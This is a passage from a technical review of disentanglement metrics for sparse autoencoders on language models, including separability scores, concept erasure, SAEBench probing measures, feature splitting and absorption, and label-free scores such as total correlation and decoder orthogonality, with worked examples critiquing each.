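For both neurons the mixture is (0.5, 0.5), and log₂ 2 is 1, so *D* is the square root of the divergence. The square root raises small values proportionally more. Neuron B provides only 0.03 bits of information about the concept but scores 0.17, and the average score for the two neurons is 0.45, although their average divergence is only 0.28 bits.

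When the concepts are equally common, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mutual information between the neuron and the label. The square of the score is therefore the same ratio of information to entropy that MIG uses, but without subtracting the value for the second-most informative neuron. A neuron with a published score of *D* = 0.405 supplies 16 per cent of the information needed to identify the concept, and one with *D* = 0.680 supplies 46 per cent.

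### Results for Gemma-2-2B

Fereidouni and colleagues computed the score on five labelled datasets: parts of speech (4 classes), AG News topics (4), emotions (6), DBpedia encyclopedia categories (14) and named entities (7). They compared Gemma's own coordinates with four sparse autoencoders:

| Representation | Latents active on average | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
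|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 latents, 285 active | 1 in 57 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16,000 latents, 116 active | 1 in 141 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 latents, 197 active | 1 in 333 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| 65,000 latents, 93 active | 1 in 705 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

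Every sparse autoencoder scores higher than the base model on every dataset. Of two autoencoders with the same width, the sparser one always scores higher. The same gap between autoencoder and base model appears in a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, where the score on DBpedia rises from 0.436 for the base model to 0.718 for its sparse autoencoder. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders, especially larger ones, disentangle concepts better.

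### Does separability predict clean erasure?

If separable neurons are useful, it should be easier to remove one concept from them without harming the others. To test this, Fereidouni and colleagues had the models classify texts and altered the activations just before the output. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, weakens an activation *x* according to how typical it is of the target concept *i*:

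π = *f*ᵢ(*x*) / Σₘ *f*ₘ(*x*),  new activation = (1 − π)*x*

The method leaves activations unchanged if they are more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's mean. Full masking, the crudest alternative, sets the neurons most active for the concept to zero.

The two neurons in the worked example show why separability should help. If concept 1 is the target, a low activation of neuron A has π = 0.9 and a high one has π = 0.1. Erasure then removes, on average, 82 per cent of the activation for texts about concept 1 and 18 per cent for texts about concept 2. For neuron B it removes 52 and 48 per cent, so erasing one concept damages the other almost as much.

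Fereidouni and colleagues measured how much more accuracy and confidence the model lost on the target concept than on the others after erasure. They compared four sparse autoencoders with the base model on five datasets, which gave 40 comparisons across the two measures. Erasure by posterior probability was more selective in the sparse autoencoder than in the base model in 38 of the 40, while full masking was more selective in only 19. On AG News, for example, the difference in accuracy loss with erasure by posterior probability was 0.347 in the base model and 0.601 in the largest, sparsest autoencoder.

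The 19 comparisons in which full masking did better on the sparse autoencoders were 15 of the 20 by accuracy but only 4 of the 20 by confidence. On parts of speech, full masking reduced accuracy as much for the other classes as for the target. In the largest, sparsest autoencoder, both fell by 0.676.

The count of 38 does not hold for partial suppression in general either. AURA, which weakens each neuron by a fixed factor based on how well it distinguishes the target, did better on the sparse autoencoders in all 40 comparisons. But two methods that use only the target's own distribution did better on them in 22 and 29 comparisons, counting from the paper's tables. The gains were most consistent for methods that compare the target with the other concepts.

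Selective erasure may also do more general damage. In the DeepSeek model, erasing parts of speech by posterior probability raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, by 0.27 in the base model and 7.08 in the sparse autoencoder.

Across both models and all datasets, the separability score had a correlation of 0.771 with the selectivity of partial erasure and 0.657 with that of full masking. Much of the first correlation comes from the gap between base models and sparse autoencoders. For the 25 sparse-autoencoder results alone, it is about 0.56, calculated from the published tables. There are also clear exceptions. On emotions, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.291 to 0.643, while the average selectivity of partial erasure rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. On parts of speech, the least separable of Gemma's four autoencoders had the most selective erasure on average.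 The score therefore helps somewhat to predict erasure, but it is a weak guide to which of two sparse autoencoders will work better.

### From separable to disentangled

Even a perfect score would not show that a neuron encodes only one factor, because the score covers one set of labels at a time. Suppose a neuron has these activations:

| | Present | Past |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0 | 1 |
| Sports | 10 | 11 |

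The neuron never takes the same value for business and sports, so it scores 1 for topic. It also never takes the same value for present and past, so with fine enough bins it scores 1 for tense too. Computing the score for more label sets would therefore make this neuron look better, even though it mixes topic and tense.

Fereidouni and colleagues address part of this problem. In an appendix to the 2025 version, they examine three highly separable neurons on six news items with mixed topics. One item, labelled business, is about Microsoft and Dell winning a software deal with the Air Force. For this item, all three neurons had activations within their business range but shifted towards science and technology, which Fereidouni and colleagues consider consistent with polysemantic encoding. The shift could equally be a correct response to an article that is partly about technology. The test also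 covers only topics from the same label set, not attributes such as tense.

The paper's limitations section covers only the number of histogram bins and the drawbacks of using more. It omits the effects of averaging over neurons, of the single-concept rule and of small samples, all of which follow from how the score works.

**Concepts spread over many neurons.** Averaging *D* over neurons gives a low score to a concept that many neurons encode weakly. If a layer has 100 neurons like B with independent noise, its score is 0.17, but a linear classifier that counts how many of them are high is right about 98 per cent of the time. The concept might even have a subspace of its own that isn't aligned with individual neurons. A low score for a base model is therefore weak evidence of entanglement. Unlike DCI, the average also gives every neuron equal weight, however little it predicts.

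The single-concept rule, which assigns a score of 1 to a neuron that is active for only one concept, can give very different scores to neurons that carry the same information. Suppose a base-model coordinate has one fixed value for 13 of the DBpedia categories and another for the fourteenth. It detects the fourteenth category perfectly but can't distinguish the others from each other, so its *D* is only 0.31. A sparse latent that is active for the fourteenth category and zero for the rest carries the same information but gets 1. The rule rarely applies to base-model coordinates because they are almost never exactly zero.

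The rule also gives high scores to latents that are almost never active. A latent that is active on a single text always gets 1, and one that is active on two random AG News articles gets 1 about a quarter of the time. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a measure that avoids this. Its separation error is the number of inputs where a unit is active but the concept is absent, plus the number where the concept is present but the unit is inactive. Dividing this error by the sum of the number of inputs where the unit is active and the number where the concept is present, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the F1 score. A latent that is active on just one of 100 sports articles, and on nothing else, has an F1 of 0.02 for sports.

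Judging by the published averages, zeros probably played little part in the scores. In the largest, sparsest dictionary, a latent is active on about one in 705 tokens. A latent that is nearly always inactive carries very little information, so if the distributions included the zeros, the average score for DBpedia could not exceed about 0.04. The reported average is 0.680. Either the distributions leave out the zeros, the rule accounts for much of the average, or the average covers only latents that are active unusually often.

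If zeros are left out, most latents have few activations to estimate a distribution from. At one token per text, the 100,000 DBpedia training texts would give the average latent in that dictionary about 140 activations, or ten per category. Small samples make distributions look more different than they are. Suppose a latent is active on five business and five sports articles, with activation strengths drawn from the same uniform distribution over 2,048 bins. The chance that at least one business article shares a bin with a sports article is about 1 per cent, so a plain histogram would almost always give a score of 1. Fereidouni and colleagues use 2,048 bins but smooth the estimates, which should reduce this error without eliminating it.

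They do account for rare activation in the erasure experiments by excluding latents that are active on fewer than 10 per cent of a concept's texts, but they don't mention a similar exclusion for the separability score. If 93 latents are active on a typical text, at most 930 can pass that threshold for any one concept, about 1.4 per cent of the dictionary. The erasure results may therefore concern a small and unusually active minority of the latents that enter the score.

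Small-sample error would also produce the pattern in the results. On parts of speech and DBpedia, the four Gemma dictionaries rank exactly by how rarely their latents are active. On the other three datasets, the middle two swap places, but the dictionary whose latents are least often active still ranks first, and the one whose latents are most often active ranks last. Real specialisation could produce the same order. Recomputing the scores with shuffled labels would show how much of each score is due to chance, but the paper reports no such baseline.

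*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides related evidence from outside language, using vectors that represent places on Earth. Its score is different, and is high when the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other. Sparse autoencoders with a frozen decoder reached much of the score of fully trained ones, and a large part of the score came from the sparse code itself. If this also holds for text, some of the rise from 0.405 to 0.680 on DBpedia would occur even with a dictionary that had learned nothing about the model.

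## Scores for sparse features: small probes and ablation

DCI, MCC and the other scores that match latents to labels work poorly for sparse autoencoders, because a dictionary may have 65,000 latents while a labelled collection of texts covers a few dozen concepts at most. Researchers therefore test one labelled concept at a time, checking whether a few latents contain it and whether removing those latents affects only that concept.

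The training objective doesn't measure this. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that a dictionary of unlimited width could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent and still reveal nothing useful about the model. Their test suite, SAEBench, has eight measures, which they computed for more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs. Three of the measures address the narrower question: k-sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

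All three can use Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled by gender and profession. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) kept only the male professors and female nurses, and trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell the two professions apart. Profession and gender always coincide in these texts, so the classifier could use either. To find out which it used, they tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its output matched profession 61.9 per cent of the time and gender 87.4 per cent. These figures imply that it correctly identified the profession of about 99 per cent of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this task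 to compare methods of removing gender from the classifier.

### k-sparse probing

A k-sparse probe is an ordinary linear probe that may use only *k* latents. To test a dictionary for the concept "nurse", an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Encode each biography with the sparse autoencoder and average each latent's activation over the tokens.
2. For each latent, compute the difference between its average on nurses and on everyone else, Δᵢ = |*ā*ᵢ(nurse) − *ā*ᵢ(other)|.
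3. Keep the set *T* of the *k* latents with the largest differences, and train a logistic regression on them alone.
4. Report its accuracy on new biographies.

The score is therefore

Accuracyₖ = share of new texts for which Σ_{i∈T} *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + *b* is positive exactly when the person is a nurse

SAEBench averages this over 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which also cover product reviews, news topics, languages and programming languages. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and *k* is 1, 2 or 5. For a widely used dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports accuracies of 0.76 for *k* = 1, 0.80 for *k* = 2 and 0.87 for *k* = 5.

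The rule for choosing latents is crude because it compares raw activation strengths. Suppose one latent has a strength of 1 for every nurse and 0 for everyone else, and another averages 12 for nurses and 10 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 10. The second has the larger difference in means (2 against 1), so a probe with *k* = 1 uses it and is right about 54 per cent of the time, although the first identifies nurses perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues chose the rule because it takes little compute and earlier work had found that it performed about as well as more complex ones.

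A high score also depends on which texts the evaluator used. If the texts describe only male professors and female nurses, the latent whose activation differs most between the two groups might be one for "she" and "her". A probe on it could be almost perfect, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the dictionary has a latent for nurses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the same latent was the best one in three tasks on different AG News topics, with an AUROC of about 0.99 each time. They attribute its success to differences in text length.

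### Spurious correlation removal

SCR uses the correlation that would mislead a k-sparse probe. It starts with a classifier that relies on gender and measures how much removing a few gender latents improves the classifier's predictions of profession.

1. Train a classifier to predict profession from the activation vectors of male professors and female nurses. Its accuracy on the balanced set is *A*_base.
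2. Train a second probe, with weights *w*, to predict gender.
3. Rank the latents by their contribution to the gender probe, *I*ᵢ = (*w·d*ᵢ)(*ā*ᵢ(women) − *ā*ᵢ(men)), where *d*ᵢ is the latent's direction in the dictionary.
4. Remove the set *L* of the *N* latents with the largest contributions, positive or negative, from every vector: *h*′ = *h* − Σ_{i∈L} *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.
5. Apply the classifier from the first step, without retraining, to the changed vectors of the balanced set. Its accuracy is now *A*_abl.
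6. Train a new classifier on balanced texts. Its accuracy, *A*_oracle, is the best one could hope for.

SCR = (*A*_abl − *A*_base) / (*A*_oracle − *A*_base)

A latent ranks high in step 3 only if its activation differs between women and men and its direction affects the gender probe's output. For a linear probe, *I*ᵢ is exactly how much removing the latent shrinks the gap between the probe's average outputs for women and for men.

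SCR automates a method that relied on a person's judgement. Marks and colleagues inspected 67 latents that influenced their classifier, from several places in the network, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. A classifier trained on balanced texts reached 93.0 per cent, so the equivalent SCR is 26.6/31.1, or 0.86. When they instead removed the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender, accuracy on profession was again 88.5 per cent, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 62.9 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for the latents chosen by hand. SCR uses only overall accuracy, so both sets of removals get the same score.

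In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge first with a language model and then with the gender probe. Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81. The probe makes the procedure fast, but it needs gender labels, which the original method was designed to avoid.

SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where sentiment replaces gender. If the biased classifier already does well on a pair, the denominator can be so small that a slight improvement produces a large score. For example, if *A*_base is 0.90 and *A*_oracle is 0.93, an improvement of one percentage point gives an SCR of 0.33.

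### Targeted probe perturbation

Few datasets have two labels that an evaluator can make coincide, so Karvonen and colleagues designed TPP for a single set of classes. With biographies, the classes are five professions. The evaluator trains one probe per profession to distinguish that profession from a mix of the others, then ranks the latents by their contribution to each probe, this time counting only positive contributions. The evaluator then removes the top *N* latents for profession *i* and measures the accuracy of every probe, again without retraining the probes.

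Let *A*ⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for profession *j* before the removal and *A*ᵢⱼ its accuracy after the removal of the latents for profession *i*. Then

TPP = mean over *i* of (*A*ᵢ − *A*ᵢᵢ) − mean over *i* ≠ *j* of (*A*ⱼ − *A*ᵢⱼ)

The first term is the damage to the intended probe and the second is the damage to the others. (The published formula has the subtractions the other way round, which would make good results negative, but the published scores are drops in accuracy.) Suppose the drops for three professions, in percentage points, are:

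| Latents removed for | Professor probe | Nurse probe | Surgeon probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Nurse | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| Surgeon | 1 | 14 | 25 |

The intended drops average 26.7 points and the others 5.5, so TPP is 0.21. Most of the unintended drops are between the nurse and surgeon probes, perhaps because both use a latent for medicine. TPP penalizes this, although medicine is a reasonable concept for a dictionary to contain. The score assumes that different classes should share no latents, which is less plausible the more similar the classes are.

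If half of each probe's test texts belong to its profession, accuracy can't fall much below 50 per cent, so a probe that starts at 95 per cent limits TPP to about 0.45. Real scores for small *N* are far below that. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives these values for the same dictionary of 16,000 latents:

| Latents removed | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
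| 50 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Karvonen and colleagues present their main results for the removal of 20 latents, which lowers probe accuracy on the intended profession only 7 points more than on the others. TPP keeps rising up to 500 latents, too many for a person to inspect. SCR peaks at 50, probably because removing more latents also removes information about profession along with gender.

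SCR and TPP are computed in nearly the same way, but they rank dictionaries differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP was highest for dictionaries with more than 400 latents active at a time, while SCR was highest at moderate numbers. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, briefly fine-tuned sparse autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions. For one common design, this raised the k-sparse probing score and lowered SCR. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using SCR or TPP to compare dictionaries.

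### Effects on a probe and effects on the model

For SCR and TPP, SAEBench records the language model's activations once, edits them and passes them to a probe, without putting them back into the model. This makes the scores quick to compute, at about six minutes per dictionary for SCR and two for TPP on one consumer graphics card. RAVEL, which puts the edited activations back into the model and checks its answers, takes 45 minutes.

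A high score therefore shows that a few latents affect a probe, but not that they affect what the model writes. The model may not use the direction that the gender probe relies on. It may also have the same information at other tokens, so it could keep writing "she" after an edit that makes the probe fail.

SCR and TPP are limited even as evidence about the representation, because they reuse the original probes after the removal. They wouldn't detect the kind of leakage found in BERT, where a new probe could still predict gender after an erasure. Marks and colleagues checked for such leakage by retraining their classifier on the male professors and female nurses after removing the 55 latents. The classifier could have relied on gender again if gender were still easy to find, but its output matched gender only 52.0 per cent of the time on the balanced set, and its accuracy on profession rose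 to 93.1 per cent.

A dictionary also gets no credit for anything it fails to reconstruct. The formula *h*′ = *h* − Σ*a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ leaves the reconstruction error in the vector, so if part of the information about gender is in that error, no choice of latents will remove that part.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, a latent for mathematics might be replaced by one for algebra and another for geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, where one latent was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L".

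Splitting lowers the k-sparse probing score even when every latent is clean. Suppose half the texts have a concept, and the concept is divided equally among *m* latents that are never active together or on any other text. A probe on *k* of them, with *k* no larger than *m*, has an accuracy of

½ + *k*/(2*m*)

When a feature is split across two latents, the probe's accuracy is 0.75 for *k* = 1 and 1 for *k* = 2. When it is split across ten, accuracy is still only 0.75 for *k* = 5. Chanin and colleagues use this pattern to detect splitting, counting an added latent as part of the split if it raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

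Splitting affects SCR and TPP because both are computed after removing a fixed number of latents. If 40 latents contribute equally to the gender signal, removing 20 leaves half of it. This may be why larger dictionaries often did worse in SAEBench. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, SCR fell for most designs. They considered whether this was because a fixed number of removals is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but SCR also fell for most designs with other numbers of removals, up to 500. The main exception was the Matryoshka design, which trains each of several nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the vectors on its own. This encourages the smallest subset to represent general concepts without splitting them.

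Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a defect. Chanin and colleagues consider it harmless as long as the parts are easy to identify, since separate latents for "l" and "L" may be useful. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, object that it hides the general concept the model uses and fills the dictionary with variants of known concepts. The three scores penalize splitting whenever the labels are broader than the latents. The split dictionary would score better with labels for algebra and geometry instead of mathematics.

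### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent appears to track a concept but is inactive on some examples because a more specific latent has taken over its role. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" probe's direction as the main latent's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

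An ablation tested whether the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction. Removing the latent weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When that component was deleted from the direction first, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

This happens because training favours keeping few latents active. Let *g* and *s* be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". On the token "short", a clean dictionary activates both latents, each with a strength of 1. If (*g* + *s*)/√2 replaces the second direction, the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive, and the new latent alone gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2. This reduces the number of active latents from two to one and the total strength from 2 to about 1.41. Jin and colleagues prove that both common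 ways of enforcing sparsity, penalising total strength and limiting the number of active latents, favour this solution.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one could occur only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

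SAEBench has a separate score for absorption, based on first letters. For each token it adds up how much of the letter probe's direction *p* comes from the main latents for that letter and how much from others:

absorption = Σ_{others} *a*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ*·p*) / [Σ_{others} *a*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ*·p*) + Σ_{main} *a*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ*·p*)]

A token's value is 1 if only the "short" latent contributes and 0 if the main latents account for the whole signal. The score is the average of these values over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

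Absorption and splitting affect k-sparse probing differently. If a concept is split across two latents, adding the second latent to the probe may recover it. But if latents for dozens of individual words have each absorbed part of "starts with S", each additional latent corrects the probe on only one word.

With SCR, absorption can force the evaluator to either leave some of the unwanted signal in place or delete some of the signal that should be kept. Suppose biographies of midwives are nearly always about women, and a "midwife" latent has absorbed the direction for "female". If the evaluator removes only the general "female" latent, the representations of midwives' biographies still encode gender. Removing the "midwife" latent as well deletes evidence that the person is a nurse.

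TPP can even reward absorption. In the example with three professions, removing a shared latent for medicine damaged the probes for both nurses and surgeons. If the "nurse" and "surgeon" latents each absorbed the medicine direction, removing one would not affect the other profession's texts. TPP would then rise even though the dictionary no longer had a reliable latent for medicine.

### Sparse probes and ordinary logistic regression

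If sparse latents correspond to concepts, they should make good inputs for classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They encoded Gemma-2-9B's activation vector for the last token using dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents, then trained sparse probes on 16 or 128 of those latents. For comparison, they trained logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network on the original vector.

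For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score, once with sparse probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test scores of the two chosen methods. Choosing by test score would have favoured the larger set of candidates. In the tests with wrong labels or changed texts, where validation data would be misleading, they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression.

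| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; slightly lower average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 per cent flipped | No average gain |
| Changed texts | 8 datasets, some of them translated | Often worse than logistic regression |

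Kantamneni and colleagues repeated all but the last test on Llama-3.1-8B, with similar results. They also examined an advantage that earlier work had reported for sparse probes that use every token of a text. These probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6 per cent of datasets, but the share fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could also use all the tokens.

The changed texts revealed a weakness in individual latents. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 when the sentences were in French. It did not activate at all on the French translation of the phrase, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English texts but not for the concept in general.

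One result favoured a single latent. Many sentences in a standard dataset of grammatical judgements seemed to be mislabelled, so Kantamneni and colleagues corrected the labels by a majority vote of three language models. On the sentences where the vote and the original label disagreed, a latent for ungrammatical text was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. A classifier with only one input cannot easily learn the annotators' mistakes.

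A dictionary can do worse than logistic regression without being entangled. Like any linear probe on the whole vector, logistic regression is hardly affected by linear mixing, and it can use information that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

The results with scarce data are more relevant to disentanglement. If a few latents contained the concept, a sparse probe would only have to find them, so it should need fewer examples than a probe that must fit thousands of weights. On average, the sparse probe did not have this advantage. On almost all datasets, accuracy kept rising as Kantamneni and colleagues let the probe use more latents, up to 512, which suggests that most of these concepts are spread across more than a handful of latents.

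Comparing the dictionary with the same number of raw coordinates is a fairer test of whether it concentrates concepts at all. Karvonen and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2B. K-sparse probes on raw coordinates had an accuracy of 0.65, and probes on every sparse autoencoder's features did significantly better.

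## Scores that need no labels

The scores described so far need labelled texts, so they can assess only the concepts that somebody thought to label. Scores that need no labels instead measure whether latents are statistically independent, whether the directions in a dictionary are distinct, whether training runs agree, or whether a language model can describe the latents. Because the data alone cannot determine the factors, each of these scores depends on an assumption about what a disentangled representation looks like.

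### Statistical independence

If the generative factors vary independently, the latents of a disentangled code should too. Total correlation measures how far they are from doing so. Alafrange and colleagues, who trace the measure to a 1960 paper by Watanabe, include it among LatentVerse's disentanglement scores. It is the sum of the latents' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole code:

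TC = Σᵢ *H*(*c*ᵢ) − *H*(*c*₁, …, *c*_L)

Total correlation is 0 when the latents are independent, and lower values count as better. The entropy of the whole code is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so LatentVerse treats the code as Gaussian, which gives

TC = ½ log(Πᵢ σᵢ² / det Σ)

where σᵢ² is the variance of latent *i* and Σ is the covariance matrix.

Real concepts are rarely independent, and when they correlate, the true factors can score worse than a mixture of them. Suppose two factors are jointly Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of 0.6. A code that outputs these factors has a total correlation of −½ log(1 − 0.6²), or 0.22 nats. A code that outputs their sum and difference has a total correlation of 0, because the sum and difference of two variables with equal variances are uncorrelated. The second code therefore scores better, even though each of its latents mixes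 both factors. Principal component analysis produces uncorrelated coordinates from any data, so under the Gaussian formula it gets a perfect score on any language model, whatever its coordinates encode.

Total correlation can also reward feature absorption. Suppose one token in ten starts with "s" and one in a thousand is the word "short". In a clean dictionary, the "starts with S" latent is active whenever the "short" latent is. The total correlation of the pair, computed only from whether each latent is active, is 0.0023 nats. If the "short" latent absorbs the general one, so that only the "short" latent is active on that word, total correlation falls to 0.0001 nats.

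Alafrange and colleagues describe the Gaussian formula as exact when each latent is Gaussian, but the latents must also be jointly Gaussian. For example, suppose one latent is a standard Gaussian variable and another is the same variable with its sign flipped at random. Each is Gaussian and their covariance is 0, so the formula gives 0, although each latent determines the other's absolute value. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are even further from jointly Gaussian because they are almost always zero.

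The score also depends on sample size. Even for independent Gaussian latents, chance correlations in *n* samples add about *L*(*L* − 1)/(4*n*) nats, which is about 42 nats for 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 samples. With fewer samples than coordinates, the determinant is 0 and the score is infinite.

### Distinct directions in the dictionary

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder has a direction, so one can look for overlap between latents without running any text through the model. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for dictionaries trained on sentence embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare texts. Their decoder orthogonality score is the average absolute cosine between two different directions:

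DO = [1/(*m*(*m* − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} |*d*ᵢ*·d*ⱼ|

Here the *m* directions all have length 1, and a score of 0 means that they are all perpendicular. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use a similar score, dictionary disentanglement, for image classifiers that base their decisions on a list of concepts. It counts only positive cosines and subtracts their average from 1:

DI = 1 − [1/(*m*(*m* − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} max(0, *d*ᵢ*·d*ⱼ)

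Both scores assume that separate concepts have roughly perpendicular directions. But in a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are roughly perpendicular. Take two random unit vectors and choose the axes so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For large *d* its distribution is close to Gaussian, and the mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable centred on 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Therefore

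mean |cos| ≈ √(2/(π*d*))

For Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates, the mean absolute cosine similarity between random directions is 0.017. Dictionary disentanglement is 1 minus the contribution of the positive cosines, which is half of that mean, so it is about 0.992 for a random dictionary. A random dictionary is therefore almost perfect on both scores, even though it has learned nothing.

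Shin and Kim's dictionaries had orthogonality scores between 0.037 and 0.041 in 1,024 dimensions, where lower is better. Random directions would score 0.025, though Shin and Kim call 0.041 remarkably low. Their widest dictionary reconstructed the embeddings best but had the worst orthogonality.

Alshami and colleagues found high scores for all three of the sparse-autoencoder models they tested. They caution that the score is a "geometric redundancy diagnostic" and does not directly measure whether the concepts are interpretable. It also detects redundancy poorly, because it averages over all pairs of directions, so a few exact copies barely change it. The table compares three dictionaries of 12,288 directions in 1,024 dimensions. The values for the second and third follow from the formulas.

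| Dictionary | Decoder orthogonality ↓ | Dictionary disentanglement ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, from Shin and Kim | 0.041 | at least 0.959 |
| Random directions | 0.025 | 0.988 |
| 1,024 perpendicular directions, each repeated 12 times | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The last dictionary gets the best scores even though eleven-twelfths of it is redundant. Looking only at each direction's nearest neighbour would expose the copies. But it would also penalize dictionaries in which related concepts, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", have similar directions, and there is no obvious reason related concepts shouldn't.

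### Agreement between training runs

If a network learns the real factors, it should learn them again when retrained from different random weights. Duan and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to rank image models, calling the method unsupervised disentanglement ranking. They trained each configuration several times and preferred models whose latents matched those of the other runs. They reasoned that factors can be mixed in many ways but separated in only one, apart from order and scale.

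Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, compared how networks changed over the course of training. They trained variational autoencoders on dSprites with various numbers of latents and strengths of regularisation, repeating each configuration with different seeds. After each pass through the data, they recorded the responses of the decoder's hidden units to a fixed set of images, which showed which images produced similar responses at that stage. They then placed all the runs of a configuration in a common space and measured the average distance between them, expecting this distance to be smallest for the most disentangled configurations.

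With 25 runs per configuration, the method's ranking had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with rankings from three scores that use the true factors, including MIG. With five runs, the correlations were 0.54 to 0.60. So stable learning and disentanglement tend to go together for variational autoencoders on simple images. One reason may be that these networks behave much like principal component analysis, so different runs tend to settle on the same axes. But the method scores a whole configuration, so it can't identify the good runs within that configuration, and Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed matters a great deal.

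Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose applied the agreement test to sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained the autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only the initial weights. They then matched latents one to one between runs, once by decoder directions and once by encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

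Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained with different seeds for a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. For Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents shared 42 per cent. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

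Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a single number for agreement, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. It is MCC with the directions from another run in place of the true factors, and cosines in place of correlations:

PW-MCC = (1/*m*) max_π Σᵢ |*d*ᵢ*·d*′_π(i)|

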